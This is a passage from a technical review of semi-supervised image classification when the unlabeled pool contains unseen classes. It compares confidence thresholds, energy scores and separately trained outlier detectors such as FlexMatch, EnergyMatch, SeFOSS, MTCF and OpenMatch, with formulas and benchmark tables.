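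| 100 from CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, 86.5% of classes unseen | 48.3% | 49.7% | 44.6% | 42.8% |

UASD was the best method in all three. SWA also beat the baseline each time, by 2.1 to 3.7 points, so more than half of UASD's gain was achievable without any filter. *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022), a survey, reports that UASD gained up to 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under heavy mismatch, but this compares it with earlier semi-supervised methods, several of which had fallen well below the baseline. Other researchers have since re-tested UASD.

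### How much contamination remains

The share of unseen-class images left after filtering depends heavily on their share of the original pool. If 60% of 10,000 unlabeled images belong to unseen classes, a filter that keeps 80% of seen-class images and 20% of unseen-class ones leaves 3,200 seen-class and 1,200 unseen-class images, so about 27% of the filtered pool still belongs to unseen classes.

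- Of the 4,000 seen-class images, it keeps 3,200 and loses 800.
- Of the 6,000 unseen-class images, it keeps 1,200.

Of the 4,400 images kept, 1,200 (27%) must have wrong pseudo-labels because they belong to unseen classes. Any seen-class images with wrong pseudo-labels add to that figure. If only 30% of the pool is unseen, the same filter keeps 5,600 seen-class and 600 unseen-class images, so about 10% of the kept images must have wrong pseudo-labels. It also discards 1,400 useful images instead of 800.

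In general, if π is the unseen share of the pool, a the fraction of seen-class images that the filter keeps and b the fraction of unseen-class images that it keeps, then

$$\frac{\text{unseen kept}}{\text{seen kept}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{b}{a}$$

This filter has b/a = 1/4, so it divides the ratio of unseen-class to seen-class images by four. That is enough for a mildly contaminated pool but not for a heavily contaminated one. If 90% of the pool were unseen-class, 69% of the kept set would be too. To reduce the unseen-class share to 10% in the pool with 60% unseen, while keeping 80% of the seen-class images, the filter would have to keep only about 6% of the unseen-class ones.

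AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unseen-class images are. UASD sets its threshold on seen-class validation images, which gives some control over a, the share of useful images kept, but b depends on how the network responds to classes absent from the validation set.

### Thresholds that adapt to the network

A fixed threshold of 0.95 leaves much of the unlabeled pool unused early in training. Adaptive methods lower the threshold to admit more images, which can speed up training a lot. In *FlexMatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. After 200,000 steps, FixMatch, which uses the fixed threshold, had an accuracy of 56.4%, while FlexMatch, which uses an adaptive one, had 94.3%.

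FlexMatch gives each class its own threshold. It counts σ(c), the number of pool images that the network has assigned to class c with a confidence above 0.95, and treats a low count as a sign that the class is hard to learn. The threshold for class c is then

$$\tau(c)=0.95\cdot\frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)},\qquad \beta(c)=\frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma(c')}$$

Suppose 2,000 images count toward "horse", the leading class, and 500 toward "cat". Then β for cat is 1/4 and its threshold is about 0.14. With six classes, the largest probability is always at least 1/6, or about 0.17, so every image whose top class is cat enters training, however low the network's confidence. Early in training, while most of the unlabeled images have yet to reach a confidence of 0.95, FlexMatch divides by the number of images below 0.95 instead of the leading class's count, so all the thresholds start at zero and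 rise gradually.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, dropped the fixed 0.95 altogether. FreeMatch's overall threshold is a running average of the network's confidence on the unlabeled pool:

$$\tau_0=\frac{1}{K},\qquad \tau_t=\tau_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,(m_t-\tau_{t-1})$$

where m_t is the mean confidence on the unlabeled images in the current batch and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average moves. The threshold starts at 1/K, which practically every image passes, and rises with the network's confidence. FreeMatch then lowers it for classes that the network predicts less often. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the usual rationale, which is that low thresholds speed up early learning and higher ones later suppress wrong pseudo-labels.

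That reasoning treats a low-confidence image as a seen-class image that the network hasn't learned yet. The mathematical example that Wang and colleagues use to motivate FreeMatch has two classes, and every unlabeled point comes from one of them. In a pool with unseen classes, low confidence may be the only sign that an image is a truck. A truck with 0.4 for cat fails FixMatch's threshold but would pass FlexMatch's threshold for cat in the example above. Raising the threshold later may not exclude the truck, because by then the network may have trained on it often enough to be confident that it is a cat.

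Unseen-class images can also lower the thresholds. In FlexMatch, trucks that the network confidently labels as horses add to the horse count, which lowers the threshold for every other class. In FreeMatch, unseen-class images directly affect the average confidence that sets the threshold. Suppose confidence averages 0.9 on seen-class images and 0.6 on unseen-class ones. A pool of only seen classes gives a threshold of 0.9, but a half-and-half pool gives 0.75, so a truck with confidence 0.8 passes. UASD also uses an average confidence, but computes it on seen-class images only, so the pool's make-up doesn't directly lower the threshold.

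Low thresholds can increase error even without unseen classes. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs in which some digits are more common than others, FlexMatch had an error rate of 8.2% with 40 labels, compared with 3.8% for FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues think that the rarer digits never reached the highest class's count of confident predictions, so the thresholds for those digits stayed low and kept admitting wrong pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues had to keep FreeMatch's threshold between 0.9 and 0.95 on the same data set.

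Results on STL-10, which has ten labeled classes and 100,000 unlabeled images, some showing other kinds of objects, suggest the opposite. With four labels per class, the error was 36.0% for FixMatch, 29.2% for FlexMatch and 15.6% for FreeMatch. With so few labels, the benefit of learning from more of the unlabeled images may have outweighed the harm from extra contamination. Some unseen-class images may even have helped. *SSB* deliberately trains on every image with confidence above 0.95, seen class or not, on the grounds that many outliers resemble seen-class images closely enough to serve as extra variations of them.

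The STL-10 results are inconclusive because the unlabeled images have no class labels, so nobody can count how many unseen-class images passed each method's filter. The error rates also come from each run's best checkpoint, which hides any late decline like the one Chen, Zhu and colleagues observed. With 1,000 labels, the gap between FixMatch and FreeMatch was only 0.6 points.

Yu and colleagues counted the unseen-class images that received pseudo-labels when the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 were the seen classes. Both FixMatch and FlexMatch pseudo-labeled more of these images than the same training procedure did with an energy score in place of softmax confidence. They also added SVHN's digits to a CIFAR-10 pool, with four labels for each of the ten classes. FixMatch reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% in their standard test with a clean pool. Its 0.95 confidence threshold therefore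 gave little protection even against images as unlike the seen classes as house numbers.

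## Filtering by energy scores

Unlike softmax confidence, the energy score depends on the overall size of a network's logits. It is computed from the same logits and needs no extra network or training, so an energy threshold can easily replace a confidence threshold.

### From logits to energy

The score comes from ordinary outlier detection. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, treated the logit f_k(x) of image x for class k as a negative energy and combined the K classes into a single number, the free energy:

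$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Low energy suggests a seen class and high energy an unseen one. The temperature T sets how much the smaller logits count. When T is close to zero, the energy nearly equals minus the largest logit, and as T grows, the classes count more equally. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 and found that larger ones made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. They recommend T = 1. *CATCHFed* (2025), a paper on semi-supervised training across many separate devices, describes this value as the usual choice.

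At T = 1, the largest logit still dominates. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) shows that the logarithm of the sum lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K. With three classes, the energy is therefore within 1.1 of minus the largest logit. Three made-up images show how energy and confidence can disagree.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy |
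|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| 4, −4, −5 | 0.9995 | −4.0 |
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | −10.3 |

Two images with logits (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5) get the same confidence because the gaps between their logits are the same. The second image's logits are all 6 lower, so its energy is 6 higher. A filter that keeps images with energy below −8 would keep the first and drop the second, which no confidence threshold can do.

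The two filters disagree in the opposite direction on an image with logits (10, 9, 1). These logits give strong evidence for two classes, as might happen with a dog that looks like a cat. A confidence threshold of 0.95 drops this image, while an energy cut-off of −8 keeps it. The energy filter therefore keeps some hard seen-class samples that a confidence filter discards, but their pseudo-labels are also more likely to be wrong.

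The two scores are related by a simple identity at T = 1:

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

For familiar images, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues say this is why confidence is a poor detector.

Exact ties like the one in the table are probably rare in a trained network. A cross-entropy step adds as much to the last-layer weights of the labeled class as it subtracts in total from those of the other classes. These steps therefore leave the sum of the class weights unchanged, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks it toward zero. Any image's logits then add up to roughly zero, so two images with identical class probabilities have nearly identical energies. The two scores still differ because confidence depends mostly on the top class's lead over the runner-up, while energy depends on its lead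 over the average class.

Liu and colleagues tested energy scores on a network trained with all of CIFAR-10's labels, using six sets of outliers. With each cut-off set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the confidence filter accepted 51.0% of the outliers on average and the energy filter accepted 33.0%. In a pool with equal numbers of seen-class and unseen-class images, switching from confidence to energy at these rates would cut the unseen-class share of the accepted images from about 35% to 26%.

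With energy scores, the average AUROC rose only slightly, from 90.9% to 91.9%. AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0% for house numbers and from 88.5% to 85.2% for textures. So the advantage of energy scores depends on where the cut-off is set. The network also misclassified only 5.2% of CIFAR-10 test images, whereas a semi-supervised classifier with few labels is less accurate when it starts filtering.

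### The link to data density

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to trust energy. In an energy-based model, the energy determines a probability density p(x), which measures how common inputs like x are:

$$\log p(x)=-\frac{E(x)}{T}-\log Z$$

The constant Z is the same for every image, so ranking images by energy also ranks them by density. Softmax confidence lacks this property because it also depends on the largest logit, which varies from image to image. *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to predict how well a pre-trained network will suit a new task, shows this by writing confidence in terms of energy.

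But the equation only defines a density, and nothing in ordinary classifier training makes that density match the data. Adding 5 to all of an image's logits lowers its energy by 5 but doesn't change its class probabilities, an ambiguity that *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) points out. The cross-entropy loss doesn't change either, so a classifier could in principle get every label right and still assign energies arbitrarily. The same survey describes NODE-SAFE, a method for graph networks that limits how much the size and sum of the logits may vary during training.

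*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that earlier outlier scores can be suboptimal. It proposes modeling each class's features as a Gaussian cluster and computing an energy from those clusters. Under that model, the energy matches the true log-likelihood.

The practical argument of Liu and colleagues is that training lowers the energy of the training images. A short calculation shows when this holds. Suppose a small cross-entropy step of size η acts directly on the logits, and let q_k be the target probability for class k. Each logit changes by η(q_k − p_k), and at T = 1, raising a logit by one small unit lowers the energy by p_k units. The energy therefore changes by about

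$$\Delta E \approx \eta\Big(\sum_k p_k^2-\sum_k p_k q_k\Big)$$

For an ordinary label y, the second sum is p_y. If the label is already the network's top class, p_y is at least as large as the sum of squares, so the energy falls or stays the same. But if the network gives 0.1 to the correct class and 0.9 to a wrong one, the sum of squares is 0.82 and the step raises the energy. Low energy therefore seems to reflect how firmly the network has learned to classify such images. Such images are often, but not always, common in the training data.

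A trained classifier may also give some classes larger logits whatever the image shows, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy. Without this correction, a bias toward "horse" would lower the energy of every truck that the network takes for a horse. The averages are harder to estimate with only a few labels per class.

### EnergyMatch and InPL

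Yu, Li and Lee (2022), in *EnergyMatch*, changed one step of FixMatch. An image gets a pseudo-label if the energy of its weak copy is below a cut-off τ_e, whatever its confidence:

$$w(u)=\mathbb{1}\big[E(\alpha(u))<\tau_e\big]$$

The pseudo-label is still the network's top class, and the network still trains on the strong copy. The 2023 version of the method is called InPL, for "inlier pseudo-labeling".

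Yu and colleagues mainly aimed to help with rare classes, and tested unseen classes as a secondary question. They call an image "out-of-distribution" if it is far from the data the network currently trains on. Such an image may belong to a seen class, and they expect it to enter training later, once pseudo-labeled images have filled the gap between it and the training data. This gradual expansion makes sense for an unusual dog if dogs are a seen class, but it is risky if trucks are an unseen class, because a few wrongly admitted trucks can make the next one look in-distribution.

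InPL worked well on imbalanced classes, the problem it was designed for. In a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest, Yu and colleagues measured 73.0% accuracy for FixMatch and 76.1% after replacing only its pseudo-labeling rule with InPL's energy rule. For the three rarest classes, the share of images with correct pseudo-labels doubled. With balanced classes, the energy rule raised accuracy by about 2 points on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 40 labels, and by 1.6 points on ImageNet with 100 labels per class. In the other balanced tests, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, its accuracy was within half a point of FixMatch's.

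Yu and colleagues also tried the rule on the CIFAR-10 pool with added SVHN house numbers, again with 40 labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 pool | CIFAR-10 and SVHN pool |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 92.9% | 62.6% |
| FlexMatch | 95.1% | 60.0% |
| EnergyMatch | 94.9% | 67.0% |

EnergyMatch was 4.4 points more accurate than FixMatch on the contaminated pool and 2.0 points more accurate on the clean one, so only about 2.4 points of its lead can come from better resistance to house numbers. The cut-off in this test was −10, stricter than the −8 in the standard CIFAR-10 runs, which may explain part of the difference. The house numbers still lowered EnergyMatch's accuracy by 28 points. All these figures come from a single random seed.

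The 2023 version also repeats the test of Oliver and colleagues with six labeled animal classes, this time with 40 labels per class. The methods performed about equally when few of the pool's classes were unseen, and InPL had the lowest error when many were. Each vehicle class again replaced an animal class, so part of InPL's lead could come from making better use of the few animals left.

Yu and colleagues tuned the energy cut-off by cross-validation and settled on −8 for CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, −9.5 for the imbalanced CIFAR-10, −11 for CIFAR-100 and −12.5 for its imbalanced version. More classes can lower the energy even if the largest logit stays the same, but by no more than log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. The rest of the difference between cut-offs must come from the logits. On balanced CIFAR-10, any cut-off from −7.5 to −9.5 worked about equally well, while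 lower ones rejected too many useful images. Yu and colleagues list as a limitation that energy values have no clear meaning.

They also found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels fell to 80.6% at T = 10. The scale of the energy scores may partly explain this. If the ten logits add up to zero, the energy at T = 10 can't be higher than −23, so a cut-off of −8 would accept every sample in the pool.

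### Safe-Student and SAFER-STUDENT

EnergyMatch leaves out high-energy images, but He, Han and colleagues (2022) train on them too in *Safe-Student for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*. A teacher network picks out likely seen-class and likely unseen-class images from the pool, and a student network learns from both groups.

The teacher ranks images by "energy discrepancy". *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch* (2024) describes this score as an energy difference based on the logits that separates seen from unseen classes more precisely than confidence does. Any offset shared by both energies cancels out in the difference, which would help with the arbitrary constant in the logits.

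Zhanlo's *Safe-Student*, the public code for the method, includes an example run on CIFAR-10. The run pre-trains the teacher, then trains the student with two cut-offs, 0.6 and 0.5, over three rounds of the teacher-student loop. It uses six seen classes, 2,400 labels, 20,000 unlabeled images and a mismatch ratio of 0.6. It also sets aside 5,000 validation images, more than twice the number of training labels, though someone with that many labeled images would probably rather train on most of them.

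*CaliMatch* (2025) explains that Safe-Student pushes the student's predictions toward a uniform distribution for the images that the teacher flags. With six animal classes, the target for a flagged truck is 1/6 for each class. This reverses the effect of a pseudo-label on energy. If the student gives the truck a probability of 0.90 for horse and 0.02 for each other animal, the sum of squares is 0.812. By the formula above, a step toward "horse" then changes the energy by about −0.09η and a step toward the uniform target changes it by about +0.65η, so one correct detection can undo several wrong pseudo-labels on the same truck.

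Wrongly flagging a seen-class sample does more harm in Safe-Student than in a filter that discards flagged samples. If the teacher flags a blurry deer, such a filter only loses a training example, whereas Safe-Student trains the student to be unsure about the image. Early in training, the flagged group probably contains many hard seen-class samples like this.

Rundong He and colleagues report that Safe-Student clearly outperformed earlier methods on several data sets. He also led the later paper *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, which criticizes the usual tests of such methods.

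*SAFER-STUDENT for Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning With Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023), the journal successor, keeps the teacher and student but replaces energy discrepancy with a general scoring framework called "Discrepancy with Raw". It also changes both parts of the student's training. A new loss bounds the student's energy on images that the teacher classifies as unseen-class, and a weighted loss on those it classifies as seen-class is meant to reduce confirmation bias.

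### SeFOSS

Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision*, use energy in a method called SeFOSS. They measure the energies of the labeled images rather than choosing a raw energy value by hand. For the first 50,000 of 400,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the network trains on the labels and on a self-supervised task that uses the whole pool. The task is to predict an image's features after weak distortion from its features after strong distortion, which requires no class labels.

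After those steps, SeFOSS computes the energy of every labeled image. It takes the median S_m and the interquartile range S_iqr, which is the width of the middle half of the values, and sets three numbers:

$$\tau_{\text{id}}=S_m-0.2\,S_{\text{iqr}},\qquad \tau_{\text{ood}}=S_m+1.3\,S_{\text{iqr}},\qquad m_{\text{ood}}=S_m+1.9\,S_{\text{iqr}}$$

(Wallin and colleagues print 1.3 and 1.9 the other way round. The penalty below would then always be zero, so this is presumably a slip.) From then on, an image with energy below τ_id gets a pseudo-label as in FixMatch. One with energy above τ_ood counts as a suspected outlier, and its penalty is

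$$\max\big(0,\; m_{\text{ood}}-E(u)\big)^2$$

which pushes the energy up until it reaches the margin m_ood. Images between the two cut-offs contribute only to the self-supervised task.

If the median were −12 and the interquartile range 4, the cut-offs would be −12.8 and −6.8 and the margin −4.4. A dog with an energy of −13 would get a pseudo-label, but one at −9 would not. Training would push a truck's energy from −6 up toward −4.4. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly sorts samples into three groups by energy.

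The cut-off for pseudo-labels is strict. It lies below the median energy of the labeled images, so more than half of them would fail it. New images of the same classes would probably fail more often, because the network has not trained on their labels and so tends to give them higher energies.

Liu and colleagues had already used this kind of penalty, along with one that lowers the energy of familiar images. This cut the share of outliers wrongly accepted on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3%. But they took their training outliers from a huge separate collection of web images and removed every image that also appeared in CIFAR. SeFOSS has only suspected outliers, some of which belong to seen classes. On CIFAR-10, Wallin and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.0001, compared with 5 for self-supervision.

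Wallin and colleagues trained variants of their method on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels to see which parts mattered, and added CIFAR-100 images to the unlabeled data as the unseen classes.

| Training on the pool | Outlier score | Accuracy on seen classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervision only | Confidence | 93.87% | 0.89 |
| Self-supervision only | Energy | 93.87% | 0.90 |
| With pseudo-labels | Energy | 93.74% | 0.90 |
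| With energy penalty | Energy | 93.85% | 0.91 |
| With both | Energy | 93.73% | 0.92 |

For the same network, energy scores gave an AUROC 0.01 higher than confidence scores, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Adding pseudo-labels and the energy penalty raised AUROC by another 0.02 but did not improve accuracy. The supervised baseline had an accuracy of 75.6% and an AUROC of 0.74, so self-supervision accounted for nearly all of the improvement. This suggests that good features matter much more here than the choice between energy and confidence scores.

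Performance also depended on the kind of outlier. Wallin and colleagues ran a test with 7,500 labels and CIFAR-100's classes as the seen classes. AUROC was 1.00 for house numbers and random noise, but 0.83 for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, which look more like the seen classes. On ImageNet-30, with 20 seen classes and 2,600 labels, SeFOSS reached 92.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.97. OpenMatch, which uses separate outlier detectors, reached 89.6% and 0.96.

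Wallin and colleagues also varied the pseudo-label cut-off on CIFAR-100 from −30 to −5. Giving pseudo-labels to more images raised accuracy on the seen classes but lowered AUROC, so the best setting depends on whether one cares more about classifying animals or about spotting trucks. (They attribute this to lowering the cut-off, though under their own rule only a higher one admits more images.)

### How training moves the energy

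Energy has no lower limit, whereas confidence can't exceed 1. If training doubles the size of the features, the logits double too, and an energy of −10 becomes about −20. Minimizing cross-entropy tends to increase the logits even for images the network already classifies correctly, although weight decay limits their growth. A fixed cut-off of −8 might therefore reject most of the pool early in training and accept nearly all of it later, including many trucks.

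SeFOSS adapts its cut-offs to the network only once, at the end of pre-training, and keeps them for the remaining 350,000 steps. One could instead recompute them regularly, as UASD does with its confidence threshold. The labeled training images would be poorly suited to this, because the network fits them more closely than anything in the unlabeled pool. Held-out labeled images would better reflect how the network's scores change, but would leave fewer of the scarce labels for training.

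Energy scores are also vulnerable to the feedback loop that reinforces mistakes. A pseudo-label is the class the network scores highest, so training on it tends to lower the image's energy, whether the image belongs to a seen or an unseen class.

Wallin and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and CIFAR-100 images in the pool, the energy-based AUROC was 0.74 for the supervised baseline and 0.69 for FixMatch, even though FixMatch was far more accurate on the seen classes. When they increased the unseen share of the pool, AUROC dropped quickly for FixMatch and two similar methods, while SeFOSS stayed around 0.9 until about 70% of the pool was unseen. But with only 1,000 labels, FixMatch scored slightly higher than the baseline, at 0.66 against 0.62. The baseline classified only 54.5% of seen-class test images correctly with so few labels, so its features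 may have been too poor for the comparison to reveal any damage.

The energy penalty in SeFOSS counteracts the loop only for truck images whose energy is above the upper cut-off. If a truck already looks enough like a horse for its energy to fall below the lower cut-off, SeFOSS gives it a pseudo-label, which lowers its energy further.

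## Separately trained outlier detectors

Confidence and energy both come from the classifier's logits, which are trained only to tell the seen classes apart. A second output head is a small extra layer on top of the same features, with its own weights and loss, so it can serve a different purpose and can have an output that means "none of the seen classes".

### What a second head can learn from

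A softmax classifier trained on six animal classes must give a truck probabilities that sum to 1 across those classes. A head with six separate yes/no outputs doesn't have this constraint, so it can give the truck 0.1 for horse and less for every other animal.

Outlier detectors are hard to train because a binary classifier normally learns from labeled examples of both classes, and no images from unseen classes, such as trucks, are labeled. One workaround is to train the detector to predict whether an image came from the labeled or unlabeled set, since every labeled image belongs to a seen class and an unlabeled image may not. Another is to let the seen classes stand in for the unseen ones. A classifier head trained to tell cats from dogs and frogs might also reject trucks.

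### MTCF: scores that start out wrong

In *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, Yu, Ikami and colleagues (2020) used each image's source, either the labeled set or the unlabeled pool, to train an outlier detector. Their method, MTCF, stores an outlier score between 0 and 1 for every image. Labeled images start at 0 and all pool images start at 1, including the cats and dogs among them. A second head learns to predict these scores with a cross-entropy loss. From the tenth epoch on, the head's prediction for each pool image replaces its stored score after every epoch.

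A short calculation shows why this can separate cats from trucks. Let p_l(x) and p_u(x) be how common images like x are in the labeled set and in the pool. If such images currently have the stored score s_t, the prediction that minimizes the loss is

$$s_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_l(x)+p_u(x)}\;s_t(x)$$

If 40% of the pool is vehicles, animals are 0.6 times as common in the pool as in the labeled set. Each update multiplies the animals' score by 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so it falls from 1 to 0.38, then 0.14, then 0.05. No labeled image looks like a truck, so the factor for trucks is 1 and their score does not change.

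This only works if the network gives similar images similar scores. A network that memorized every image would output 0 for each labeled cat and 1 for each cat in the pool, and the scores would never change. Yu and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that a high learning rate makes networks less likely to memorize wrong labels. Another risk is that, in this idealized model, the score of any outlier with some resemblance to the labeled images also eventually falls toward 0. For example, if some trucks resemble horses, so that images like them are a tenth as common in the labeled set as in the pool, each update multiplies their score by 0.91, and ten updates reduce it from 1 to 0.39.

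The detector trains alone for 100 epochs. After that, MTCF also trains the classifier with MixMatch, an older semi-supervised method, using the pool images with low outlier scores. Yu and colleagues tested MTCF on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 10,000 outliers from other sources mixed into a pool of 44,750 seen-class images. For comparison, they measured the AUROC of softmax confidence.

| Outliers | Accuracy, MixMatch | Accuracy, MTCF | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, MTCF |
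|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet photographs | 82.4% | 86.4% | 50.9% | 98.9% |
| Photographs of scenes | 76.3% | 86.7% | 54.3% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.8% | 87.3% | 32.4% | 100% |
| Uniform noise | 72.9% | 85.5% | 45.4% | 100% |

MixMatch reached 87.7% accuracy with a clean unlabeled pool, so MTCF recovered most of the lost accuracy. Softmax confidence performed close to chance on the photographs and worse than chance on the noise.

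Yu and colleagues also put UASD's confidence filter into MixMatch. With TinyImageNet outliers, the filter kept 66% of the seen-class images, compared with 99% for MTCF. Accuracy was 83.5%. This fits the earlier worry that a cut-off at the average confidence throws away many useful images.

These outliers were probably easy to detect. The photographs came from other collections and had been shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, so the detector may have picked up traces of the resizing as well as unfamiliar objects. When Yu and colleagues used CIFAR-10's animals as seen classes and its vehicles as unseen ones, the outliers reduced accuracy less, by about 3 points, and MTCF beat MixMatch by 2 points.

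### Otsu's automatic cut-off

A score between 0 and 1 still needs a cut-off. MTCF uses Otsu's method, which originally separated the foreground of a picture from its background by pixel brightness. It tries every possible cut-off t, splits the scores into two groups, and picks the split with the largest value of

$$\omega_0(t)\,\omega_1(t)\,\big(\mu_0(t)-\mu_1(t)\big)^2$$

where ω₀ and ω₁ are the two groups' shares of the images and μ₀ and μ₁ their average scores. It needs no labels and no tuning, but the product ω₀ω₁ is largest when the groups are equal in size, so the method leans toward even splits.

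Otsu's method, which picks the cut with the largest between-class variance, can put the threshold in the wrong place when outliers are rare. Suppose a pool has 48 easy animals with score 0, 48 hard ones with score 0.3 and 4 trucks with score 1. Cutting between the animals and the trucks gives a variance of 0.96 × 0.04 × 0.85² = 0.028. Cutting between the easy and the hard animals gives 0.48 × 0.52 × 0.35² = 0.031, so Otsu's method discards the 48 hard animals along with the trucks. With 30 trucks instead of 4, it picks the correct cut, which has a variance of 0.131 against 0.076 for the other.

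Yu and colleagues observed a failure of this kind. They varied the number of scene photographs in the pool, again with 250 CIFAR-10 labels.

| Outliers added | Share of the pool | MixMatch | MTCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 76.3% | 86.7% |
| 20,000 | 31% | 70.3% | 85.8% |

At 4% contamination, the outliers did no visible harm, but the filter lowered performance by more than 3 points. Yu and colleagues blame the cut-off and suggest choosing it manually instead. But choosing it well would require some idea of how contaminated the pool is, and Otsu's method was attractive because it didn't require this.

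### OpenMatch: one yes/no classifier per class

OpenMatch avoids the problem with a cut-off that doesn't depend on the pool. Saito and colleagues give each seen class its own small sub-classifier, which outputs a probability q_k(x) that image x belongs to class k. The labeled images of class k are the positive examples and all other labeled images are negative ones. For a batch of B labeled images, the loss is

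$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ova}}=-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[\log q_{y_b}(x_b)+\min_{k\neq y_b}\log\big(1-q_k(x_b)\big)\Big]$$

The first term raises the probability for the correct class, and the second lowers it for only the hardest negative, the wrong class with the highest probability. If a labeled cat gets 0.7 for cat, 0.4 for dog and less for the others, the loss is −log 0.7 − log 0.6, or about 0.87, and the training step adjusts only the cat and dog outputs. With 80 seen classes, summing over all the wrong classes would give 79 negative terms for every positive one, most of them already close to zero. Using only the hardest negative places each class's boundary just outside its nearest neighbor.

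Nothing in this loss mentions trucks, and a boundary that separates cats from dogs may well leave trucks on the wrong side. The supervised baseline in the earlier comparison had this kind of head and still detected vehicles poorly. OpenMatch therefore adds two losses on the pool. One is the entropy of each yes/no output, which is smallest when the output is close to 0 or 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{em}}=-\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b}\sum_{k}\Big[q_k(u_b)\log q_k(u_b)+(1-q_k(u_b))\log(1-q_k(u_b))\Big]$$

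The other is soft consistency. It compares the outputs for two random crops of the same image, T₁(u) and T₂(u):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{oc}}=\frac{2}{\mu B}\sum_{b}\sum_{k}\big(q_k(T_1(u_b))-q_k(T_2(u_b))\big)^2$$

The entropy loss has the same weakness as a pseudo-label, because it pushes a truck that scores 0.6 for horse toward 1. The consistency loss pulls the scores for different crops of an image together without favoring either answer. If one crop of the truck scores 0.7 and another 0.3, both move toward the middle. Saito and colleagues hope that a smoother detector will make the entropy loss push in the right direction more often.

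The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ova}}+\lambda_{\text{em}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{em}}+\lambda_{\text{oc}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{oc}}+\lambda_{\text{fm}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{fm}}$$

where L_cls is ordinary cross-entropy for the classifier and L_fm is FixMatch's loss on the pool. The weight λ_em is 0.1, and λ_oc is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 and 1 for CIFAR-100. For the first 10 of 512 epochs, λ_fm is 0. After that it is 1, and each epoch the method sorts the pool again:

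1. The classifier picks its top class for an image, say horse.
2. If the horse sub-classifier's output is below 0.5, the image counts as an outlier and FixMatch doesn't use it.
3. Otherwise the image goes to FixMatch, whose 0.95 confidence threshold still applies.

Saito and colleagues didn't tune the 0.5, which is the natural dividing line of a yes/no classifier.

### OpenMatch's original results

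OpenMatch misclassified 10.4% of seen-class test images when trained with 50 labels for each of CIFAR-10's six animal classes. The best earlier error rate was 20.3%. Its AUROC was 99.3%, compared with 96.6% for MTCF. Saito and colleagues also ran tests with 100 labels per class on the CIFAR data sets and with 10% of the images labeled on ImageNet-30. The table gives error rates on the seen classes.

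| Data set | Seen / unseen classes | Supervised baseline | FixMatch | MTCF | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 30.5% | 29.8% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55 / 45 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 / 20 | 34.7% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet-30 | 20 / 10 | 20.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 10.4% |

FixMatch used 128 unlabeled images per batch here instead of its usual 448. Later papers report much lower errors for it, and also report that OpenMatch collapsed in some runs with fewer labels.

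The consistency loss mattered a great deal. Saito and colleagues measured AUROC on CIFAR-10 without FixMatch, so that pseudo-labels couldn't affect the result. They also tried applying the loss to the classifier instead of the detector.

| Consistency loss | 50 labels per class | 400 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| On the classifier | 70.6% | 88.5% |
| On the detector | 81.3% | 96.8% |

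About half of the improvement therefore came from consistency training itself, and the other half from applying it to the second head. Adding FixMatch on the accepted images then raised AUROC to 99.3% in both cases. The feedback loop that reinforces mistakes in plain FixMatch seems to improve results here, since a detector that accepts mostly animal images gives the network better features, which improve the detector.

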